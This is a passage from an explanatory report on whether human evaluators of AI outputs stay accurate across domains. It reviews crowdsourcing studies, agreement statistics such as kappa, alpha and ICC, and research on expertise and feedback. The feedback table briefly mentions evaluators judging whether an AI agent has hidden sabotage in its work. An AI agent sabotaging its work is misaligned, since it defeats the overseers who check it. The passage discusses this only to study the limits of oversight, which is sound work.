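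2. The workers answer some gold questions in the new domain. For a worker with $C$ right and $X$ wrong answers, the probability of that result is proportional to $h^C(1-h)^X$, where $h$ is their unknown accuracy in the new domain. The method averages this over the values of $h$ that the worker's earlier record makes plausible.
3. It adjusts the averages, spreads and correlations to make all the workers' answers more probable.
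4. It predicts each worker's accuracy in the new domain from their earlier record, using the adjusted values.

With only one earlier domain, the prediction in the last step is approximately

$$\hat h_T = \mu_T + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_1}\,(h_1 - \mu_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the worker's accuracy in the earlier domain, the $\mu$s are the domain averages, the $\sigma$s are the spreads, and $\rho$ is the correlation. For planes, the volunteers averaged 0.58 with an SD of 0.25. For petunias, before any training, they averaged 0.55 with an SD of 0.17. The estimated correlation was 0.50. Someone who scored 0.83 on planes, one SD above average, therefore gets a predicted accuracy of about 0.64 on petunias instead of 0.55. The remaining uncertainty has an SD of about 0.15, hardly less than the 0.17 we would have without knowing anything about the person. With several earlier domains, the full formula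 also allows for overlap between them, so that being good at both elephants and clownfish doesn't count twice if it reflects the same eye for color.

Sun and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the final seven or nine workers and measured the chosen workers' accuracy on new images of the flower.

| How the workers were chosen | Petunias (7 of 27) | Lenten roses (9 of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold questions on the new flower, same number for everyone | 0.764 | 0.956 |
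| Gold questions, dropping the worse half after each round | 0.771 | 0.944 |
| Dropping the worse half, with predictions from earlier domains | 0.781 | 0.950 |
| As above, with an estimate of how fast each worker learns | 0.798 | 0.961 |
| Best possible choice | 0.914 | 1.000 |

Using the record from earlier domains raised accuracy from 0.771 to 0.781 in one group and from 0.944 to 0.950 in the other. Each volunteer answered only 30 test questions on the new flower, so the gain in each group amounts to at most about two answers. These gains closed 7% and 11% of the gap to the best possible choice. In the Lenten rose group, giving everyone the same number of gold questions worked slightly better than using the earlier record.

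These numbers can also be read more favorably. The model predicts a worker's accuracy from their record on other subjects and uses the new answers mainly to learn how the subjects are related. If it does about as well as ranking workers by their scores on the new flower, some skill probably carries over. But that ranking was a weak baseline. In the petunia group, the chosen workers were about as accurate as the whole pool had been after its first ten training questions, though the two figures may come from different images.

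Training made far more difference than selection. Ten training questions raised average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.79 in the petunia group and from 0.65 to 0.85 in the Lenten rose group. Sun and colleagues calculate that the time spent on those questions is recovered once a worker has labeled about 23 more petunia images or 33 more Lenten rose images. Most of the volunteers' early errors apparently came from not knowing what the flower looked like, which ten examples could teach them but diligence and experience with foxes could not. Ten examples of medical advice or security bugs would probably not help as much.

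ul Hassan and Curry, in *A Capability Requirements Approach for Predicting Worker Performance in Crowdsourcing*, suggest describing tasks by the human capabilities they require, and predicting performance from those. This fits Sun and colleagues' explanation of their own correlations, since people recognize both marigolds and Lenten roses by the shape of small parts. If that is right, the subject of a task may be a poor guide to which earlier record is relevant.

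### Cognitive tests and approval records

If the same mental abilities matter in many tasks, a requester could measure them directly instead of testing people on each task. In *Cognition-based Task Routing*, Feldman and Bernstein (2014) proposed assigning crowd work based on these measurements, which improved predictions in their preliminary results.

Goncalves, Feldman and colleagues, in *Task Routing and Assignment in Crowdsourcing based on Cognitive Abilities*, gave 24 people in a laboratory eight cognitive tests and eight typical crowd tasks, including judging which of two buildings is taller, identifying birds, proofreading, and deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. People's average score on the cognitive tests correlated at 0.89 with their average score on the crowd tasks. Predictions for single tasks were much weaker. When the researchers predicted each person's scores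 from everyone else's data, the correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged about 0.35.

The two figures are compatible, because averaging over eight tasks removes much of the luck and most of what is peculiar to each task. Suppose the general component makes up a quarter of the variance in every score. Two single tasks then correlate at 0.25, while two averages of eight correlate at 0.73. A company that assigns someone to one particular job should pay attention to the lower figure. (It should also remember that there were only 24 participants, none of them native English speakers, and that half of the cognitive tests and several of the crowd tasks required good English.)

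A researcher timed the cognitive tests and made sure everyone understood the instructions, so careless clicking probably explains less of the correlation than it would on an online platform. But care and skill may not be fully separable. In interviews afterwards, one participant said they would probably give up early or put in little effort on tasks they felt bad at. If that is common, someone who evaluates code diligently may be less diligent with medicine because they feel less skilled at it.

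Hettiachchi, Van Berkel and colleagues (2020), in *CrowdCog*, applied the idea to Mechanical Turk with 574 workers and four tasks. They used five short tests of abilities such as working memory and ignoring distractions, and gave workers only the tasks that a model predicted they would do acceptably. They compared this with letting anyone pick any task, and with a common filter that admits only workers who have completed 1,000 jobs with an approval rate of at least 95%.

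| Task | Anyone, any task | Assigned by cognitive tests | Approval record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentence | 58.3% | 82.9% | 82.4% |
| Counting infected blood cells | 57.8% | 72.9% | 71.7% |
| Finding objects in paintings | 65.0% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| Transcribing old handwriting | 69.5% | 70.3% | 84.7% |

People with a good approval record were 10 to 24 points more accurate on all four tasks than people who weren't screened. The record shows only that other requesters accepted their work on other jobs, not whether they knew anything about blood cells or old handwriting, so something evidently carries over between tasks. Much of it could be diligence or familiarity with the platform, since the comparison group had no screening at all. An accuracy of 58% on sentences, half of which were probably easy, suggests that some people didn't read them.

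The cognitive tests did about as well overall, but they may have screened for diligence too. Most of the workers who got no task had left after a single unit of work containing two tests, whereas 72% of those who completed all five tests got at least one task. The workers who did the tasks were therefore disproportionately those who had persisted. Different workers took part in each condition, and Hettiachchi and colleagues did not report how the same worker's accuracy on one task related to their accuracy on another, so the cross-domain correlation can't be calculated from the table.

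Other studies measure diligence more directly. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) describes research in which workers who scored higher on conscientiousness and openness in a personality test also labeled more accurately. *Precision Telemedicine through Crowdsourced Machine Learning* (Washington, Leblanc and colleagues, 2020) looked at time spent. Workers in Bangladesh, Kenya and the Philippines watched short videos of children and answered questions about their behavior, and a statistical model used the answers to estimate the probability of autism. Results differed widely between workers. In the Philippines, the average probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis ranged from 51% for one worker's answers to 89% for another's.

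Across the three countries, time spent correlated with performance at 0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variance. Within Kenya and within the Philippines, the correlation was about 0.19 and not statistically significant. Time is a crude measure of care, and requiring everyone to spend at least two minutes on each video removed the most careless work. Still, among people making a reasonable effort, most of the differences in performance on this task seem to come from something other than diligence.

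### When a worker passes the question to an AI model

All of this evidence rests on the assumption that the person who passes the test is the one doing the judging, which was never entirely safe. According to the 2021 survey, some workers use bots or share answers, and workers can sometimes identify the gold questions together if a requester keeps reusing a small set. A decent qualification test will catch a bot that clicks at random, but a worker who pastes the questions into a capable language model will often pass, and may well do better than an honest worker.

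In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants for a judging job, 30 let a model answer for them. The qualification test has ten questions and a pass mark of eight. The model gets 95% of the questions right on average, and people working alone get 70%. Nearly all the model users pass, but only about 27 of the other 70 applicants do, so model users go from 30% of the applicants to more than half of the selected workers. If the real job is in a domain where the model is right 60% of the time and people working alone are right 65% of the time, the selected workers will be right about 62% of the time, slightly less often than the original 100 applicants would have been.

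Attention checks and time limits don't reliably expose workers who use a model to do their tasks. A model can pass an attention check that requires distinguishing a woman in a white dress from a sailboat, and a worker can wait before submitting the answer. The cognitive tests in *CrowdCog* are harder to outsource because, in most of them, each item disappears after 3.5 seconds. But they only measure the worker's own ability, and the worker may still use a model for the real task afterwards.

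A company could allow AI assistance and test workers with it in the domain where they will work. The test would measure the combined accuracy of the worker and the model, which may be all the company needs to know for labeling photographs. For oversight, the choice of model also matters. If the worker consults the model that wrote the output, or a closely related one, that model is likely to miss the same errors, and the worker will be passing along the AI's assessment of its own work.

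## Agreement between evaluators of language model outputs

In the crowdsourcing studies, researchers could usually check a worker's label against a known answer. Summaries, translations and long pieces of advice rarely have one, so researchers have several people judge the same outputs and report how often they agree. Published agreement figures are therefore much easier to find than accuracy figures, but they do not measure accuracy. Evaluators might agree on medical answers as often as they do on code and still be less accurate in one of the two domains.

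### Percentage agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

*Percentage agreement* is the share of outputs on which two evaluators give the same verdict. It can be high just because one verdict is common. Two people who each approve 90% of outputs at random will agree 82% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if both people chose verdicts at random, each giving every verdict as often as they usually do. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

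Suppose two evaluators judge 100 code samples. They both approve 85, both reject 5, and disagree on the other 10, with each rejecting 5 that the other approves. They agree on 90%, and each approves 90 samples, so $p_e = 0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ and kappa is $0.08/0.18 = 0.44$. If they had both approved 45 and both rejected 45, with the same 10 disagreements, $p_e$ would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. A difference in kappa between two domains may therefore mean only that flaws are rarer in one of them.

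*Krippendorff's alpha* extends the idea to numerical scores and any number of evaluators. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) prefers it to a correlation because alpha measures agreement on the scores themselves. If one evaluator always scores two points below another, their scores correlate perfectly, but alpha is below 1.

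The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the outputs. For a single rating, it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_o^2}{\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_o^2$ is the variance between outputs, $\sigma_r^2$ comes from some evaluators being stricter than others, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining disagreement. This is a relative of the generalizability coefficient, with outputs in the place of people, and it too drops when the outputs are similar in quality. If the two disagreement terms add up to 0.5, the ICC is 0.67 when the variance between outputs is 1.0, and 0.17 when it is 0.1.

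### What agreement implies about accuracy

The correct answer doesn't appear in any of these formulas, but agreement does limit what accuracy can be. On a yes/no question, whenever two evaluators disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they agree on a share $a$ of the questions, and are both right on a share $b$, their average accuracy is

$$\frac{1-a}{2} + b, \qquad 0 \le b \le a$$

Low agreement between evaluators on factual questions proves that at least one of them is often wrong, but high agreement is compatible with almost any accuracy. Two people who agree 60% of the time can't average more than 80% accuracy, while two who agree 95% of the time could average anything from 2.5% to 97.5%.

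We can estimate accuracy from agreement if we assume that evaluators make mistakes independently. Two evaluators who are each right 90% of the time would then agree on 82% of two-choice questions, so an observed agreement of 82% would suggest an accuracy of 90%. But evaluators read the same outputs and often have similar training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose five evaluators judge 100 medical answers, half of them flawed. Twenty of the flawed answers are fluent, confident and full of citations, and four of the evaluators approve all 20. All five judge the other 80 correctly.

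| Evaluator | True accuracy | Agreement with the other biased evaluators | Score if the majority vote is the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four biased evaluators | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| The fifth evaluator | 100% | 80% | 80% |

Kappa is 1.0 between any two of the biased evaluators and 0.6 between each of them and the fifth evaluator. If a company dropped the evaluator who agreed least with the others, it would lose the only one who noticed the 20 misleading answers.

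Researchers sometimes drop outliers. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) leaves out the segments judged by one outlier among its Chinese–English annotators. That may well have improved the data, since many outliers are careless or have misunderstood the instructions. But researchers can't tell from agreement figures alone whether an outlier is careless or sees errors that everyone else misses.

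Forecasting is one of the few areas where researchers can compare people's opinions of a piece of reasoning with what later happened. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a geopolitical forecasting tournament in which participants wrote short rationales for their probability estimates and people rated the quality of those rationales. The average ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count, so length accounts for about 38% of the variance in ratings. But longer rationales did not come with more accurate forecasts, and the ratings correlated with forecast accuracy at only 0.07.

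Some of that weakness is unavoidable, because an event that a forecaster rightly considers 10% likely will still sometimes happen. But the rationales contained more information than the raters used. When a language model scored the same texts for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as extreme confidence or oversimplification, a weighted combination of its scores correlated with accuracy at 0.23. (The comparison favors the model somewhat, since Karvetski and colleagues fitted the weights to predict accuracy, and the raters had no such help.)

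Human ratings were more useful for judging forecasters than for judging single forecasts. For forecasters, the ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with accuracy, compared with 0.50 for the model. In a second, independent dataset, people's ratings of how helpful a rationale was predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as the model did. The raters could evidently recognize some good reasoning, but they also shared a preference for longer rationales, which increases agreement between raters without making them better at identifying accurate forecasts.

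### Agreement by task and by expertise

The widest comparison of agreement across tasks is in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024). They assembled 20 datasets of human judgments about text, with more than 70,000 items in all, into JUDGE-BENCH to test whether the language models of 2024 could replace human judges. The human judgments are more useful today than the models' scores, which are now mostly of historical interest. Bavaresco and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha where several people's judgments of each item were public. Some of the results are below.

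| What people judged | Who judged | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Whether reasoning in propositional logic is valid | Experts | 1.00 |
| Whether a reply is plausible in a written dialogue | Non-experts | 0.59 |
| Quality of English–German translations | Professional translators | 0.50 |
| Whether a summary is consistent with its source | Non-experts | 0.49 |
| Quality of replies from a chatbot with a persona | Experts | 0.33 |
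| Whether a chatbot's reply is safe | Crowd workers | 0.14–0.16 |
| Quality of news summaries | Non-experts | 0.11 |
| Quality of Chinese–English translations | Professional translators | 0.09 |
| Quality of replies in conversations about a set topic | Experts | 0.08 |

Experts are at both the top and the bottom of the table, so the task seems to affect agreement more than credentials do. Even a task's subject and format predict agreement poorly. Professional translators scored both sets of translations on the same 0–6 scale, but alpha was 0.50 for one language pair and 0.09 for the other. The translators were native speakers of different target languages, so the difference could come from the translators, the languages, or the Chinese–English translations being closer to one another in quality.

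JUDGE-BENCH can't isolate the effect of expertise, because experts and non-experts mostly judged different material. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) compares translators with non-translators on the same language directions. Kappa was 0.33 among translators and 0.27 among non-translators for English–German, and 0.24 in both groups for English–Russian. Translators agreed with each other little more than non-translators did, although they may still have been more accurate.

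On graded judgments, each of the 2024 models correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria. They also warn that people and models may agree because they have similar biases. If so, a company that selects evaluators for agreeing with an AI judge could favor the more superficial ones.

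Evaluators tend to agree more on narrow questions than on broad ones. In *DITING* (2025), a study of web-novel translation, kappa was 0.94 on specific points such as idioms and tense, and 0.84 to 0.85 on general qualities such as tone and fluency. That gap is small compared with the differences in the table, so evaluators can agree closely even on style.

Agreement also depends on how obvious the errors are. *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018) reports that two annotators of English-to-Croatian translations agreed less about a neural system than about an older statistical one. The neural system's mistakes were less clear-cut and harder to detect. If the same thing happens with newer models, agreement will fall as they improve, even if the evaluators remain just as skilled.

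Research plans, the hardest item on the imagined company's list, produced some of the weakest agreement. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, asked six AI models to plan a study that would use public data on gene activity to predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Two experts independently scored 21 outputs from 1 to 7 without knowing which system had written each plan, and the ICC for overall quality was −0.15.

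An estimated ICC can be negative even though the true share of variance it estimates can't be. The calculation takes the variation between the outputs' average scores and subtracts the variation that disagreement alone would produce, so the estimate is negative when the first is smaller than the second. Experts can have a negative ICC without holding opposite views. These experts differed by only 0.67 points on average, and most plans scored around 5, but they didn't agree on which plans were better.

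The disagreement between the experts undermined the study's main comparison. Yao and colleagues tested whether a package of medical research instructions for AI agents, made by the company they work for, improved research plans. Plans written with the package scored 0.39 points higher, which is less than the typical gap between the two experts. The study covered only one task, two experts and 21 outputs, so it is weak evidence about medical experts in general, but it gives some reason to doubt that a panel of two can rank research plans of similar quality.

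### The same annotators in three domains

Most comparisons across domains change the evaluators along with the material, but *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) used the same pool of annotators for all three of its domains within each language pair. The annotators read English sentences and machine translations into German, Korean or Chinese, marked the errors, and gave each translation an overall score. The German annotators were students with experience of such work, and the others were professional translators. The sentences came from news articles, European Medicines Agency documents, and log entries by shift workers at pharmaceutical and chemical plants. The same six systems translated all of them.

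Schmidt and colleagues measured how often two annotators ranked two translations of the same sentence in the same order, counting ties as a possible verdict. For German, the two agreed 55% of the time on news and 53% on medical documents. When the researchers compared the average score of two annotators with the average of two others, agreement rose to 66% on news and 63% on medical documents. On this measure, the annotators were about as consistent with each other on medical text as on news.

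The errors that annotators marked overlapped more on technical text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.37 for news, 0.43 for medical documents and 0.47 for the plant logs. But annotators marked nearly twice as many errors per segment in the logs as in the news, and the more text two people mark, the more their marks overlap by chance, so the higher overlap doesn't show that plant logs are easier to judge.

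When Schmidt and colleagues averaged each system's scores over three news sentences, agreement rose from 55% to 70%. On the plant logs, it approached 100% for larger groups of sentences. So two people can disagree about many individual translations and still agree almost completely about which system is better. This is reassuring for a company choosing between two models, but it doesn't help an auditor decide whether to block one particular action.

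The study doesn't show whether individual annotators kept their rank across domains. Schmidt and colleagues report agreement averaged over all pairs of annotators, and that average could stay the same even if the person who agreed most with the others on news agreed least with them on medical text. Only two people judged each segment of the plant logs, and two people can't be ranked by how well they agree with each other. The news and medical annotations are public, so someone could calculate how well each of the four German annotators agreed with the others. But four people can be ranked in only 24 orders, so the two domains would produce the same order by chance one time in 24. Without an answer key, the annotators would also be ranked by agreement with their colleagues, and the example of the five evaluators shows that such a ranking can be the reverse of a ranking by accuracy.

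In the study, averaging the scores of four automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations, brought them no closer to the human scores. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the metrics make the same mistakes. On medical text, for example, the metrics trained on human ratings ranked the open-source system X-ALMA above the commercial system DeepL, while people ranked X-ALMA last.

Averaging helped with the human annotators, so many of their errors differed from person to person, but they may also have shared some errors. If all four German annotators misunderstood the same medical term, the mistake would remain after averaging and make the two pairs agree more.

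### Formats, rubrics and expectations

How a company sets up the task can greatly change people's judgments. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* reports higher agreement when annotators saw two translations side by side. According to *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), translation ratings improved when the original annotator or someone else reviewed them, and when people started from the annotations of a good automatic system. The risk of starting from a machine's annotations is that if nobody notices the errors it missed, everyone will agree on the same incomplete list.

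Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested how much a judge's judgments depend on the criteria it receives. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses that are hard to judge, often because the worse response looks better. It might be at least one and a half times as long as the other, have better formatting, or sound more confident. For each pair, annotators wrote a rubric of two to ten yes/no checks after seeing only the instruction, not the responses. They had to include requirements that the instruction only implied. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks even if the user doesn't ask for them.

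Zhang and colleagues then had AI judges pick the better response using either their own rubric or one written by humans. Accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher with the human rubrics. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, since Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that superficial judging would tend to get wrong. It may also differ for human judges, but a person who uses a checklist that omits rest breaks is likely to miss them too.

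For comparison, the worked examples on measuring transfer assumed that evaluators' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points. If rubrics affect people half as much as they affected these AI judges, the quality of the rubric could easily affect accuracy more than the differences between evaluators do. A company might then test its coding evaluators with a good rubric, move them to medicine with a bad one, and wrongly conclude that their skill hadn't transferred. Agreement wouldn't reveal the problem, because people who follow the same bad rubric will tend to make the same mistakes.

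What people are told about a model can also affect how they rate it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people do three tasks with one of six language models. Each participant first saw a page that described the model accurately, as a more capable model, or as a less capable one. Before using the model, those who had seen the flattering description rated it as more useful and intelligent. After they used it, the gap narrowed but did not close.

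The quality of what participants produced depended on which model they actually used, not on how it was described to them. But quality did not predict how their impressions of the model changed. Those changes depended on whether the model had met their expectations and on how their confidence in working with it had shifted. The result about expectations is partly true by definition, since someone who says that a model exceeded their expectations will think better of it than before. The lack of a link between quality and changes in impressions is more informative, although Morabito and colleagues measured quality with an AI judge, and participants may have noticed things that its scores didn't reflect.

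Participants gave their impressions of a model as a whole, which is a different task from checking a single output for errors. Still, a company that tells all its evaluators they are reviewing its best model yet may push their verdicts in the same direction. It can avoid this by hiding which model wrote each output, as Yao and colleagues did with their research plans.

### Questions without a right answer

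Many researchers object to treating disagreement as a sign of error when the question is subjective. In JUDGE-BENCH, for example, agreement on the safety judgments is low (alpha of 0.14 to 0.16). Having too few raters does not explain this, because each conversation has roughly 70 to 120 judgments. Some raters were probably careless, but others may have read carefully and had different views about what a chatbot should say. Studies of hate speech have found that some of the disagreement is related to raters' demographics, and that a majority vote can hide the views of the group that a remark targets.

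Evaluators can be accurate only on questions whose correct answers don't depend on their preferences. Many questions about AI outputs only partly meet this condition. For example, suppose a chatbot explains how to fast for five days. An evaluator can be wrong about whether the advice could injure someone with diabetes, which is a medical question, but whether the chatbot should give the advice to adults who accept the risk is a question about values. If evaluators only report "safe" or "unsafe", their answers mix the two questions, and nobody can tell whether a disagreement comes from a mistake or from different values. If a company asks the questions separately, it can score answers to the medical question against an answer key.

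Evaluators' answers to the second question can't be scored as right or wrong, so their accuracy on it is undefined and can't be correlated with their accuracy on code. A company can still ask whether its evaluators apply their values consistently and represent the people who will use the system. It can also replace the question with a factual one, such as whether most adults in Germany would consider the reply acceptable. A survey can answer that question, so accuracy is defined again, but it now measures how well evaluators predict other people's opinions.

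It can be hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from values or from error. Repeating some questions a few weeks later would help, because someone who gives a different verdict each time is probably not expressing a settled value. A consistent verdict is harder to interpret, since a false belief about diabetes can be as stable as a moral conviction. A company could also show evaluators the relevant facts and ask them to judge again. Those who change their minds had probably disagreed about the facts. If the rest still disagree and the company removes the minority to raise its agreement score, it changes whose values the model learns and has no grounds for calling the remaining evaluators more accurate.

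## Domain knowledge and the limits of expertise

When a question about an AI output has a right answer, the most obvious reason one evaluator would do better than another is knowledge of the subject. A cardiologist will notice a wrong dose of a heart drug that a programmer would miss. If most differences between evaluators come from such knowledge, accuracy won't carry over from medicine to code, because knowing about heart drugs doesn't help anyone find a bug. The best support for this view comes from researchers who study expertise, who attribute much of what experts can do to a large store of remembered patterns from one subject.

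### What chess masters remember

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested a chess master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and tried to set it up from memory on an empty board. With middle-game positions of 24 to 26 pieces from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon shuffled the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on the real positions.

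Chase and Simon proposed that everyone can hold only about five items in mind at once, but for a chess master one item can be a familiar group of four or five pieces, which they call a *chunk*. A beginner has to remember the pieces more or less one at a time, and so does a master when the board is shuffled, because shuffling breaks up the familiar groups. An experienced programmer reviewing code presumably also relies on chunks when they recognize a familiar way of opening a file and notice that nothing closes it.

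The original experiment had only three players. In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015) repeated much of it with 25 rated players and 25 people who couldn't say correctly how a knight or a pawn moves. The two groups differed in almost every feature of the chunks they recalled from game positions, and stronger rated players tended to recall larger chunks.

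However, experts keep some of their advantage on random material, contrary to the claim in many textbooks that they lose all of it. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled random positions better than the weakest in all but one, Chase and Simon's. With an extra 400 rating points, roughly the difference between a strong amateur and a master, players recalled about five more pieces from game positions and about one more from random ones. Gobet and Simon's main explanation is that a few familiar groups of pieces turn up by chance even on a shuffled board, and a master knows more of these groups.

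The same thing happens outside chess. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 28 samples from games, music, programming, sport and other fields. The correlation between expertise and recall of scrambled material was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for weak results that probably went unpublished. Among programmers, who saw the lines of a program in random order, it was 0.36. Someone reviewing an unfamiliar kind of code may therefore keep part of their advantage. That advantage may not extend to medical answers, because a scrambled program still consists of ordinary lines of code, while a medical answer shares almost no patterns with a program.

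Even within chess, much of a player's skill depends on the type of position. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* reports that players who specialize in particular openings did about one standard deviation better on positions from those openings than on positions from other openings. A grandmaster outside their specialty would therefore play at about the level of a master. The study tested problem solving as well as recall, so it is more relevant to evaluators than the memory experiments are.

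### Radiologists looking for Waldo

Reading medical images is closer to what evaluators do, because a radiologist has to decide whether something is wrong. Sheridan and Reingold (2017) review research on how radiologists do this in *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*. In one experiment, expert radiologists detected 70% of the abnormalities in chest X-rays shown for only a fifth of a second, too briefly for them to move their eyes around the image.

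The advantage disappears with other kinds of images. Radiologists were no better than novices at finding the cartoon character Waldo in a crowd or the word "NINA" hidden in a drawing, and no better than medical students at noticing repeats in a series of faces, rooms and tools. In another experiment, medical experts and untrained people were equally good at recognizing scenes and objects they had seen before. Sheridan and Reingold also cite earlier reviewers who held that learning to read chest X-rays does not directly transfer to reading mammograms.

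Comparing groups this way shows what training adds, but that is only part of what a company needs to know. Years of reading X-rays evidently don't improve a person's ability to find Waldo, but some radiologists may still be better than others at both tasks. In the earlier formula, medical training raises a person's specific component for X-rays and leaves their general component, $g_p$, unchanged.

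Expertise can even make the correlation between evaluators' accuracy in two domains negative. In a hypothetical pool, half the evaluators are programmers, who average 80% on code and 60% on medicine, and half are nurses, who average 60% on code and 80% on medicine. Within each profession, people differ only in general ability, which shifts accuracy equally in both domains with an SD of 5 points, so those who are best at code are also best at medicine. But across the whole pool, the covariance is 25 − 100 = −75 (in squared percentage points), the variance in each domain is 25 + 100 = 125, and the correlation is −0.6. A company that kept the best coders and moved them to medicine would mostly have kept programmers, who are less accurate than nurses at medicine. It would do better to hire nurses for the medical work and use general ability only to choose among them.

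### Where practice makes people accurate

Long experience doesn't always produce expertise. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, noticed that researchers disagreed about how good experts are partly because they had studied different professions. Those who studied clinical psychologists, who predict behavior, tended to find poor judgment, while those who studied physicists tended to find skill. His examples of real expertise included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and chess masters. Experienced stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts were among those who performed poorly.

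Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reached a similar conclusion from opposite starting points. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, and Gary Klein had spent much of his studying the successes of people such as firefighters and nurses. They agreed that skilled intuition develops only under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that there are reliable cues to learn, and people need enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses in intensive care could recognize infections in newborns before blood tests did, because sick infants show early signs and the nurses soon found out whether they were right. In contrast, the political experts whom Philip Tetlock studied had no advantage over untrained newspaper readers in long-term forecasts, and Kahneman and Klein think such events are simply too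 complex to predict. (Forecasting over shorter periods, where some amateurs do excel, is a different matter.)

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are experts at some parts of their jobs and not at others. For example, auditors who are good at judging accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and believe it is the rule in professional work. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict temperature and rain better than hail. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) reports that, in forecasts of temperature and precipitation, differences between tasks were much greater than differences between forecasters. If evaluation is like this, a company deciding how far to trust a judgment may learn more from knowing the task than from knowing the evaluator.

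People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease and took their illness as confirmation of his skill.

### Which AI outputs give evaluators feedback

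Larrick and Feiler specify in *Expertise in Decision Making* that feedback has to be immediate and accurate. Evaluation work ranges from tasks that easily meet this condition to tasks that can't.

| What the evaluator judges | What they can find out afterwards |
|---|---|
| Whether a short program does what the user asked | Running it on test cases often gives an answer within seconds |
| Whether a source supports the claim that cites it | They can open the source and read it |
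| Whether a program is secure | An attack may expose a flaw, but the absence of attacks proves little |
| Whether medical advice is sound | They rarely learn what happened to the person who asked |
| Which of two essays is better | At most, whether other people agreed |
| Whether a research plan will work | The result, months or years later, if anyone carries out the plan |
| Whether an AI agent has hidden sabotage in its work | The truth about planted test cases, but nothing about real sabotage that succeeded |

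An evaluator could judge essays or research plans for years and become more confident without becoming more accurate. Physicians who grade chatbot answers have had feedback on patients throughout their careers, which should help them recognize a dangerous recommendation. But they have probably had much less feedback on chatbots, whose characteristic mistakes differ from those of a junior colleague. Reading a written answer is also a different task from examining a patient, so physicians who are skilled at one may not be skilled at the other.

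A company can supply the missing feedback by showing evaluators the correct answers to gold questions, as Sun and colleagues did when they used ten examples to teach volunteers to recognize petunias. This works only for kinds of error the company already knows how to test for. If the company instead tells evaluators how often they agreed with the majority, they will learn to predict the majority. RLHF might even produce something like the typhoid case. Evaluators who mistake confidence for quality would train the next model to sound more confident. Its answers would then seem better to them, and they would take this as proof that both the model and their own judgment were improving.

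### Experts and outsiders on hard science questions

If intelligence and effort can't replace knowledge, able people from outside a field should do badly on its hardest questions. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Experts wrote them so that people couldn't find the answers by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after adjusting for flaws the experts identified afterwards. Experts in other fields got 34% right, despite having unrestricted web access and spending an average of more than 30 minutes per question.

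Guessing alone would give 25% accuracy. If people know the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guess the rest, their accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. On that assumption, the experts knew the answers to about 53% of the questions and the outsiders to about 12%. Half an hour of searching did not make up for the outsiders' lack of domain knowledge, even though they were clever and had scientific training.

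The gap would be smaller on ordinary questions, because the question writers were trying to write questions that outsiders would get wrong. The hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, is certain to show a gap because it includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. The AI scores at release, such as 39% for GPT-4, are long out of date. An outsider who consulted a current model would probably score far above 34%, but that score would reflect the model's ability more than the outsider's.

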